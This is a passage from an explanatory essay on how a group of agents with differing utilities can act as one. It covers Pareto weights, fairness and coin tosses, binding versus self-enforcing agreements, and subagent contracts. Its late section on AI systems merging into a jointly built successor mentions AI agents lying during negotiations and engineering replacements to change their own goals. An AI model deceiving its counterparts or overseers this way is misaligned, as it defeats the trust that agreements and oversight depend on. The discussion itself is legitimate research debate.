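| California had an 80% chance, and promises bind | Atlanta | 0.75 |
| California had an 80% chance, and Bob can leave | Atlanta with probability 1/3, otherwise Boston | 1.67 |

When promises bind, the couple apply one weighted sum to the whole plan, as the frontier result requires, so Bob's relative weight is 0.75 both before and after they learn about the job. Fairness across possible worlds lowers his weight only compared with the bargain they would have struck if California had never been possible.

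When Bob can leave, his relative weight is 0.533/0.84 = 0.63 before the news and rises to 1.67 afterwards. This is a real change over time, like the increase in Ann's weight when she became rich. At 1.67, the two cities have the same weighted sum, so the couple must also remember that Bob was promised a two-thirds chance of Boston.

Being able to leave raises Bob's expected utility here from 0.80 to 0.84, while Alice's falls from 0.60 to 0.533. In the income-sharing example, by contrast, both neighbours would have had higher expected utility, before the first incomes were known, if neither had been able to leave.

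An observer who saw only the couple's choice after bad news could confuse the two departures from a fixed weighted sum. Improving Bob's prospects in California makes the couple more likely to choose Atlanta, while improving what he can get by leaving makes them less likely to. If both improve at once, they might choose Boston, and his partner might seem to the observer not to care about fairness at all.

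### Ways to explain the example away

Some critics say the couple do not violate the axiom, because "Atlanta after a failed job application" is a different outcome from "Atlanta". The composite could then have an ordinary utility function that gives Atlanta a higher value if Bob did not get the job.

But knowing that Bob missed out is not enough to predict what the couple will do. If they rule out lotteries, their second choice if the job falls through is Atlanta when the chance of the job is above 30% and Boston when it is below 30%, even though they face the same two cities in both cases. The description of the outcome would therefore have to include the odds Bob once faced, which raises the same difficulty as Broome's approach. When the best plan is a lottery between the cities, no ordinary utility function explains why the couple strictly prefer the lottery to either city.

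Another objection is that Bob should compensate Alice. If he can transfer utility to her, and each unit he gives up is worth 2 to her, they could go to Boston and he could give up 0.26. Alice would then have 1.02 and Bob 0.04, so choosing Atlanta would leave both worse off.

Garrabrant agrees that if transfers are possible at a fixed rate, the couple should maximize the sum of their utilities at that rate and then share the total. The frontier then becomes a straight line, so the weights no longer depend on the menu and the violation disappears. He chose a decision as large as where to live because it is hard to compensate someone for it. The example therefore works only if there is no good way to compensate them, which is plausible for a marriage but less so for two firms.

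Critics also object to the word "preference". They accept that a group may have good practical reasons to use the geometric rule, but they would call it a mechanism or a social choice function, because Harsanyi showed that only a weighted sum gives a group preferences that are rational in the way an individual's are. Calling the rule a form of rationality could mislead people into seeing it as an alternative to expected-utility theory for individuals.

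Garrabrant replies by asking why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't. He thinks an individual may have reason to treat her own conflicting desires the way the couple treat each other. The dispute is partly about the word "preference". The geometric rule ranks every pair of lotteries, transitively and continuously, so it is more than a procedure for settling particular disputes. But the ranking violates the independence axiom, and calling it a preference doesn't change what an observer could predict from it.

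### Fairness and coin tosses

Objections of this kind to Harsanyi's theorem are much older than geometric rationality. The economist Peter Diamond published the standard example in 1967. A government must give one indivisible good to one of two identical people, and it is indifferent about who gets it. Diamond thought, like Machina's mother, that tossing a coin was better than choosing one of them, because it gives both a fair chance. The geometric rule also ranks the coin toss higher, since giving the good to either person for certain scores 1 × 0 = 0 and the coin toss scores ½ × ½ = ¼.

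Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, work out what a group must maximize if it shares Diamond's view. They replace the independence axiom with two conditions. First, if two lotteries are equally good for the group but the members disagree about them, an even chance of each must be strictly better than either one. Second, if two lotteries p and q are equally good for the group, a 30% chance of p and a 70% chance of q must be as good as the reverse, and likewise for any other odds. Together with continuity and respect for unanimity, these conditions imply that the group maximizes a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities.

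One family of such functions is

A·(u₁² + u₂²) + 2·u₁·u₂,

where the utilities are positive and A is at least 0 and less than 1. As A approaches 1, the function approaches (u₁ + u₂)², which ranks lotteries exactly as the simple sum does. With A = 0, only the product remains. For two equally weighted members, the geometric rule is therefore one of Epstein and Segal's functions, at the opposite end from the simple sum.

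The match fails for three members. If p gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and q gives each of them 0.2, both products are 0.008. But a 25% chance of p and a 75% chance of q scores 0.0107, while a 75% chance of p and a 25% chance of q scores 0.0102. So someone who accepts both of Epstein and Segal's conditions must reject the geometric rule for larger groups.

Epstein and Segal also show how the weights must change after a lottery. In their example, only one of two people can receive a unit of health, worth 10, and there are two units of money to divide. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two are worth 3. If the group maximizes the product of their expected utilities, the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. But if person 1 wins and the group maximizes the product again, it gives all the money to person 2, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2.

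To keep to the plan, the group must count what each person would have had if the coin had landed the other way, which is 2 for person 1 and 12 for person 2. It then maximizes (u₁ + 2)·(u₂ + 12), which is 196 if they share the money and 180 if person 2 gets it all. More generally, the people whom the other outcome would have favoured get less weight afterwards, which is also why Bob's weight is lower after the bad news.

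Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975 that even if lotteries made an allocation fairer, nature already holds a lottery by giving people different genes and life histories. Epstein and Segal answer that this is no objection to valuing a fair chance. A group that judges from before birth will regard nature's lottery as fair and see no benefit in a second one. But they leave open when the judging should start and what weights apply then, and whether another coin toss would make the allocation fairer depends on these assumptions.

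Peitler suspects that the appeal of coin tosses has other sources. People may mind losing to favouritism more than losing to chance. A public toss would then give them better outcomes, so an expected-utility maximizer could prefer it too. A toss also prevents a biased arbitrator from helping a friend and is an obvious way to break ties. Setting these reasons aside means imagining an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret, and Peitler doubts that this still seems better than simply choosing someone.

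This is a good test for Diamond's example, but it is less relevant to Alice and Bob. Their plan uses no artificial lottery, and each of them benefits from an actual chance of getting what they want. Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators clearly favour one side in over 94.5% of cases. But arbitrators often have to decide who is in the right, so the figure is weak evidence about how people should treat equal claims.

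### Does fairness leave everyone worse off?

Gustafsson (2021) presents a more serious objection in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*. Prioritarianism is the moral view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The ex-ante version takes each person's expected well-being, applies a function f that rises ever more slowly, and adds up the results. If f is the logarithm, the sum ranks lotteries exactly as the geometric rule with equal weights does.

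Suppose a fair coin determines which of two choices Ann and Bob's group will face.

| Coin | Equal option (Ann, Bob) | Unequal option (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10, 10 | 18, 5 |
| Tails | 10, 10 | 5, 18 |

After the toss, whichever way the coin landed, the group compares a product of 100 with one of 90 and chooses the equal option. But if it had planned to take the unequal option either way, Ann and Bob would each have expected 11.5 instead of 10. The rule therefore leads to choices that make everyone's prospects worse. Gustafsson proves that there is a case like this for every function f of the required kind.

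The argument therefore applies to a composite that uses the geometric rule afresh after each event, but not to one that chooses a plan before the toss and keeps to it, as Garrabrant's couple do. Such a composite plans to take the unequal options because, before the toss, 11.5 × 11.5 is more than 10 × 10. If the coin lands heads, the composite still counts what each member would have had on tails, so it maximizes (a + 5)·(b + 18), which again favours the unequal option.

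Gustafsson calls this response resolute ex-ante prioritarianism. One of his two objections is that it requires judging plans from a particular moment, and any choice of moment seems arbitrary. If each person judges plans from the time of their own first choice, two people acting separately can still make everyone's prospects worse. If everyone judges plans from the beginning of time, it is unclear what expectations to assign to people who might never have existed.

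A composite that forms by agreement can justify its starting point better than a moral theory can, because the date of the agreement is a natural choice. Alice and Bob can judge their plans from the day they first made decisions together. This justification is weaker for members who join later, and it doesn't support Garrabrant's claim that the couple should follow plans they never made.

Gustafsson's other objection is that a resolute group knowingly sacrifices the interests of the worse off. After heads, it takes 5 from Bob, who would otherwise have 10, to give Ann 8 more. This is awkward for someone who believes that benefits to the worse off matter more, but less so for a composite whose members accepted the plan because it raised what each of them could expect to get.

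If the toss lands heads, however, Bob has the same reason to leave as any member whose bet has gone badly. Suppose that whoever loses the toss can leave for something worth 8, but must decide before any further lottery. To keep the loser, the composite can then choose the unequal option with a probability of at most 40%, at which the loser expects exactly 8. With a probability of 40%, each member expects 10.6 before the toss, compared with 11.5 if they could bind themselves and 10 if they applied the product again after the toss.

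## Will subagents that can make contracts end up as one maximizer?

Subagents that can make contracts will end up as one maximizer if something makes every contract binding. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how patient the subagents are. Patient subagents eventually settle on fixed Pareto weights, while less patient ones keep changing the weights or can't cooperate at all. Researchers who disagree about whether groups of agents will merge into one often make different assumptions about enforcement.

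### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, once argued that a group could avoid exploitation without becoming a single maximizer. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he describes a committee that accepts a change only if no member objects. The committee's preferences are incomplete, because it keeps what it has when members disagree. But it never pays for a series of trades that returns it to where it started, since no trade it accepts makes any member worse off.

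His main real-world example is a financial market. A market's behavior depends on how wealth is divided among its traders, which an observer can't see from prices alone. The ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's is the same kind of hidden variable.

Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that members with vetoes gain by signing contracts that fill the gaps in their joint preferences. Wentworth and David Lorell took up the question because Elliott Thornley had proposed using such gaps to design AI systems that can be shut down safely.

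Their example is a pizza that the two of them have to share.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

They start with a plain cheese pizza and get three offers, each of a pizza with a random topping. They swap only if both prefer the new pizza to the one they have.

Both subagents prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Treating disagreement as indifference doesn't produce a utility function, because anchovy would tie with both mushroom and pepperoni, which would then have to tie with each other.

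John and David also miss opportunities because of their vetoes. John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gives up that veto, they can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, and they have a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

This exchange may favour one member, depending on which offers are common. So Wentworth and Lorell use a random draw when the contract is signed to decide whether each member loses his veto. They choose the probabilities so that anchovy remains as likely as before.

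They don't work out the numbers, but we can if we suppose that each offer is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. The table shows how likely each final pizza is, in 64ths, and what each member expects.

| Who gives up his veto | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 9 | 14 | 37 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
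| John only | 1 | 13 | 13 | 37 | 3.34 | 3.16 |
| Both | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| John always, David with probability 2/3 | 1 | 9 | 17 | 37 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

Compared with keeping both vetoes, the randomized contract turns 3/64 of mushroom into pepperoni and changes nothing else, so both members gain.

The same method works whenever a group prefers B to A but can't rank C against either. The group can add a preference for C over A with one probability and for B over C with another. The first makes C more likely and the second makes it less likely, so the group can choose the two probabilities to make B more likely and A less likely while leaving the chance of C unchanged. If no such trio remains, the group can treat unranked pairs as ties, and its preferences then fit a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members will keep signing contracts until they reach this point,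 unless bargaining breaks down.

The frontier result leads to the same contract. If David's weight is twice John's, anchovy and pepperoni both score 7 and mushroom scores 4. All three contracts in the table then have the same weighted sum, which is higher than with both vetoes in place. The randomized contract is therefore a lottery along a straight segment of the frontier.

### The member who loses the draw

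With probability 1/3, David keeps his veto and John still has to give up his own. John then expects 3.16, less than the 3.23 he would get if they cancelled the contract. He signed because the draw might have gone the other way, but after losing it, he needs some other reason to comply.

A contract without a draw has the same problem. At the start, both members expect to gain from giving up their vetoes. But if they have a mushroom pizza and the last offer is anchovy, John has to accept a utility of 1 instead of 2, with no later offers to make up for it.

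The prospect of future pizzas could replace an enforcer. Suppose John and David repeat the whole procedure every week, with a new draw each time, and a broken promise brings the vetoes back forever. Keeping a promise never costs more than 1 unit of utility, and the randomized contract is worth 3/64 to each member on every later pizza. Both will comply if

(3/64)·β/(1 − β) ≥ 1,

which requires a weekly discount factor of at least 0.955. Without the draw, David gains only 1/64 per pizza, and the discount factor has to be at least 0.985. Most people are more patient than that from one week to the next, so John and David may not need a court. Members who expect to part soon probably would.

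### What else the argument assumes

Wentworth and Lorell point out that their members are oddly short-sighted. They judge each offer by the pizza itself and ignore the swaps it might lead to, even though they are far-sighted enough to sign a contract. A far-sighted John would refuse to exchange plain cheese for anchovy at the first offer. Accepting is worth 2.31 to him on average, because he would be stuck with anchovy until a sausage pizza came along, while keeping the cheese for now is worth at least 2.94.

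This combination makes sense if a designer or natural selection shapes the preferences in advance. Otherwise, Wentworth and Lorell suggest replacing the utility of each pizza with a value that accounts for future trades. This value changes as offers run out and as members learn which offers are likely, so the members may have to commit to a policy that covers every circumstance instead of a fixed ranking of toppings. That makes the conclusion much weaker, because Ann and Bob's plan with moving weights is also a policy that both accepted at the start.

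The argument also assumes that members agree about which offers are likely. If they don't, there may be no probabilities that both members find attractive. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might solve this, but efficient bets move the weights.

Critics add that contracts can be hard to write and that members may have private information. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of a good, and trade is voluntary and unsubsidized, some trades that would benefit both generally won't happen. Members who don't know each other's utilities could miss worthwhile contracts for the same reason.

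### Can the gaps stay open?

Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that a chooser can avoid dominated options without ranking every pair of options. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves this for choosers who never take a plan worse than one they could have had earlier. In the pizza example, such a chooser could compare whole policies and would reject the one with both vetoes, because both members prefer the randomized contract. But she could choose any of the three contracts in the table without ranking them.

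Wentworth objects that the examples on this side use small decision trees, which implicitly rule out many trades. He expects the gaps to matter much less in a larger world with more opportunities to trade. The reply is that the theorems hold for trees of any size. They also extend to a chooser who is wrong about which offers will come. She may make mistakes, but so would someone with complete preferences and the same false beliefs.

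Both sides can be right because they describe different ranges of choices. A contract can fill the gaps within one environment that the parties foresaw, but David and John's agreement about toppings wouldn't help them choose a drink.

### Should two agents merge?

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, is looking for a theory of agency that applies equally to the parts of a mind, to companies and to countries. In 2025 he argued that a weighted sum of the members' utilities is a poor model of a coalition. Suppose Ann and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. A composite with fixed weights either gives all the cake to one of them or is indifferent to how it is divided. If it is indifferent, a tiny incentive could lead it to give one of them everything. Ann and Bob could toss a coin for control, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the deal.

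One critic answered that any sensible merger must be on the Pareto frontier and therefore maximizes a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities. If the frontier is curved at the point the subagents choose, they can build a single maximizer with the matching weights. If it is flat there, they can toss a weighted coin to decide which maximizer to build.

Another critic thought that Ann and Bob should welcome the composite's indifference about which of them gets cake. With equal weights, the composite gives cake to whoever takes fewer resources to supply. Before they know who that will be, each expects more cake than an equal division would give them.

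Ngo agreed with this reasoning for idealized bargainers but said it quickly fails in practice. Each agent has a reason to misstate what its cake costs, and an agent that learns it will get no more cake has a reason to defect. An outsider could also manipulate the composite by selling it cheap pies on the condition that Ann eats them.

Ngo also gave the example of a married couple who divide up their decisions and so may act inconsistently. They could avoid this by letting one spouse decide everything with both sets of interests in mind, but the other would object because nothing would force the deciding spouse to keep considering their interests. Ngo therefore expects agents to prefer procedures that each member does best by following, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece.

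To put numbers on the disagreement, suppose Ann and Bob pool a budget that they can split in any proportion. On each date, the whole budget buys 12 cakes for the one whose cakes are cheaper or 10 for the other. A fair coin, flipped once after they merge, determines whose cakes are cheaper from then on. Either can leave at any time and get 4 cakes per date alone.

| Agreement | Cheaper member gets | Other member gets | Each expects before the toss |
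|---|---|---|---|
| All cake to the cheaper member | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Just enough to keep the other member | 7.2 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Equal budgets | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| No merger | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The critics are right that the first agreement is best if promises bind. If they don't, it will fail, as Ngo says, because the member who gets no cake will leave. The possibility of leaving rules out the first agreement but not an efficient merger. Among the agreements that remain possible, the second has the highest equally weighted sum, and before the toss both members also prefer it to equal budgets.

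After the toss, the relative weight of the member whose cakes cost more rises from 1 to 1.2. With those weights, every division of the budget scores the same, so the composite must also keep a record of the 4 cakes it promised. So the critics' fixed sum describes how Ann and Bob choose their agreement, and Ngo's objection explains why the weights have to change later.

### Building a successor together

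AI systems might be able to bind themselves in ways that people can't. Tim Freeman proposed that an agent could prove what program it runs by letting another agent help supervise the construction of its replacement. Both would check the program, and the old agent would then hand over its resources and shut down. If two agents replaced themselves with one successor that maximized an agreed sum of their utilities, neither would be left to break the agreement.

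Ngo objects that this works only if the agents' programs contain explicit utility functions. Two neural networks that nobody can interpret have no such functions to add together. He also thinks agents could lie during the negotiations. Ann might say she gets very angry without cake, and then have her replacement built so that this is true. This would get her a better deal but change what she wants.

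Defenders of the proposal suggested that the agents could infer each other's original goals from records of how each was trained, and negotiate over those. Ngo doubted this would be reliable, because a more intelligent agent is better at deceiving as well as at detecting deception. Another response was that agents might learn to reveal their inner workings to each other in a way both could verify.

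A member could lie to influence the initial weights, and a jointly built successor could still keep those weights fixed. Uninterpretable programs are a more basic problem, because without an explicit weighted sum of utilities there may be no successor to build.

Ngo accepts that agents with simple, legible goals can merge more easily. Companies acquire each other partly because shareholder value is a fairly clear objective. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because the rulers' interests stood in for the much messier interests of their countries.

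Subagents within one mind have no outside party to supervise them. In an earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo asks what could make their agreements binding, especially if a later self discovers that an earlier one made a serious mistake. His tentative answer is self-trust. Someone who breaks her past self's commitments gives her future self less reason to keep the ones she makes now. This resembles the threat that keeps Ann and Bob to their plan, except that Bob can punish Ann by refusing to share, while a past self has no way to punish a later one.

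### When the weights settle

If members keep an agreement only because they value their future together, whether the weights settle depends on whether any full-insurance plan is self-enforcing. Kocherlakota proves this for two members whose total income is constant and whose individual incomes vary independently from date to date. If some full-insurance plan is self-enforcing, every constrained-efficient plan converges to full insurance with probability 1. Otherwise, the split of income keeps varying, and its long-run distribution does not depend on the initial weights.

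Ligon and colleagues extend the result to total incomes that change and to incomes that depend on what happened at the previous date. They prove that above a critical discount factor, the intervals for all states overlap, so the weights settle. If leaving brings no direct penalty, there is also a lower critical value below which members can't share income at all.

The interval rule explains why the weights settle with probability 1. A ratio that lies in every state's interval never has to move. If Ann's relative weight starts above this common range, it falls to the top of the range by the first date when Bob has a high income. Bob has a high income with probability 1/3 at each date, so the chance that he hasn't had one after ten dates is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%.

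To find the critical discount factor for Ann and Bob, it is enough to check the even split, because no other constant split can work if that one fails. The richer member will accept it if

u(half)/(1 − β) ≥ u(high) + β·E[u(income)]/(1 − β),

where u(half) is the utility of half the total income and u(high) is the utility of the high income. Multiplying by 1 − β and rearranging gives

β ≥ [u(high) − u(half)] / [u(high) − E[u(income)]].

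For Ann and Bob, u(high) is ln 1.5 = 0.405, u(half) is ln 1 = 0, and the average utility of living alone is −0.096. The threshold is therefore 0.405/0.501, or about 0.81.

| Ann and Bob's discount factor | What happens |
|---|---|
| Above 0.81 | The weights eventually stop moving |
| Between 0.56 and 0.81 | The weights never settle |
| Below 0.56 | No sharing agreement survives |

The threshold is lower when living alone is riskier. If the two incomes were never equal, the threshold would be 0.738, so the patchy crop could support a permanent even split at a discount factor of 0.74. Greater risk aversion also makes full insurance easier to sustain.

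The threshold exists only because both members can leave. Kocherlakota notes that if Bob could commit himself and Ann couldn't, full insurance would always be possible as long as Ann's share was large enough. With a discount factor of 0.74, she would need about 1.035 units at every date. If the weights started equal, her relative weight would rise to 1.07 the first time she had a high income and stay there. A composite can therefore settle on fixed weights even if only one of its two members can make binding promises.

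### Where the weights settle

If the ratio of the weights starts outside the common range, it settles at the nearer end of that range. The next table gives the results for Ann and Bob.

| Discount factor | Ratios (Ann/Bob) that can last forever | Where a ratio of 2 settles | Where a ratio of 1.1 settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.96 to 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 to 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
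| 0.95 | 0.87 to 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 to 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.10 |

More patience widens the range, but some initial agreements still can't last. Even as the discount factor approaches 1, Bob would do better alone at any ratio above about 1.20.

Initial weights affect patient composites for longer than impatient ones. With a discount factor of 0.95, composites that start with weights of 1 and 1.1 keep different weights forever. With a discount factor of 0.74, the initial weights stop mattering once each member has been rich.

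Weights that have settled can move again if circumstances change. With a discount factor of 0.85, a permanent even split is worth 0.138 more to the richer member than leaving. If the value of leaving rises by more than that, no constant split is self-enforcing and the weights will start to move again.

Outside enforcement can make up for a lack of patience, but unequal weights require stronger enforcement. With a discount factor of 0.74, a penalty of 0.133 for leaving is enough to sustain the even split. Keeping Ann's weight permanently at twice Bob's would require a penalty of about 1.69, nearly 13 times as much. Bob would have to accept two thirds of a unit at every date, even when he had earned 1.5.
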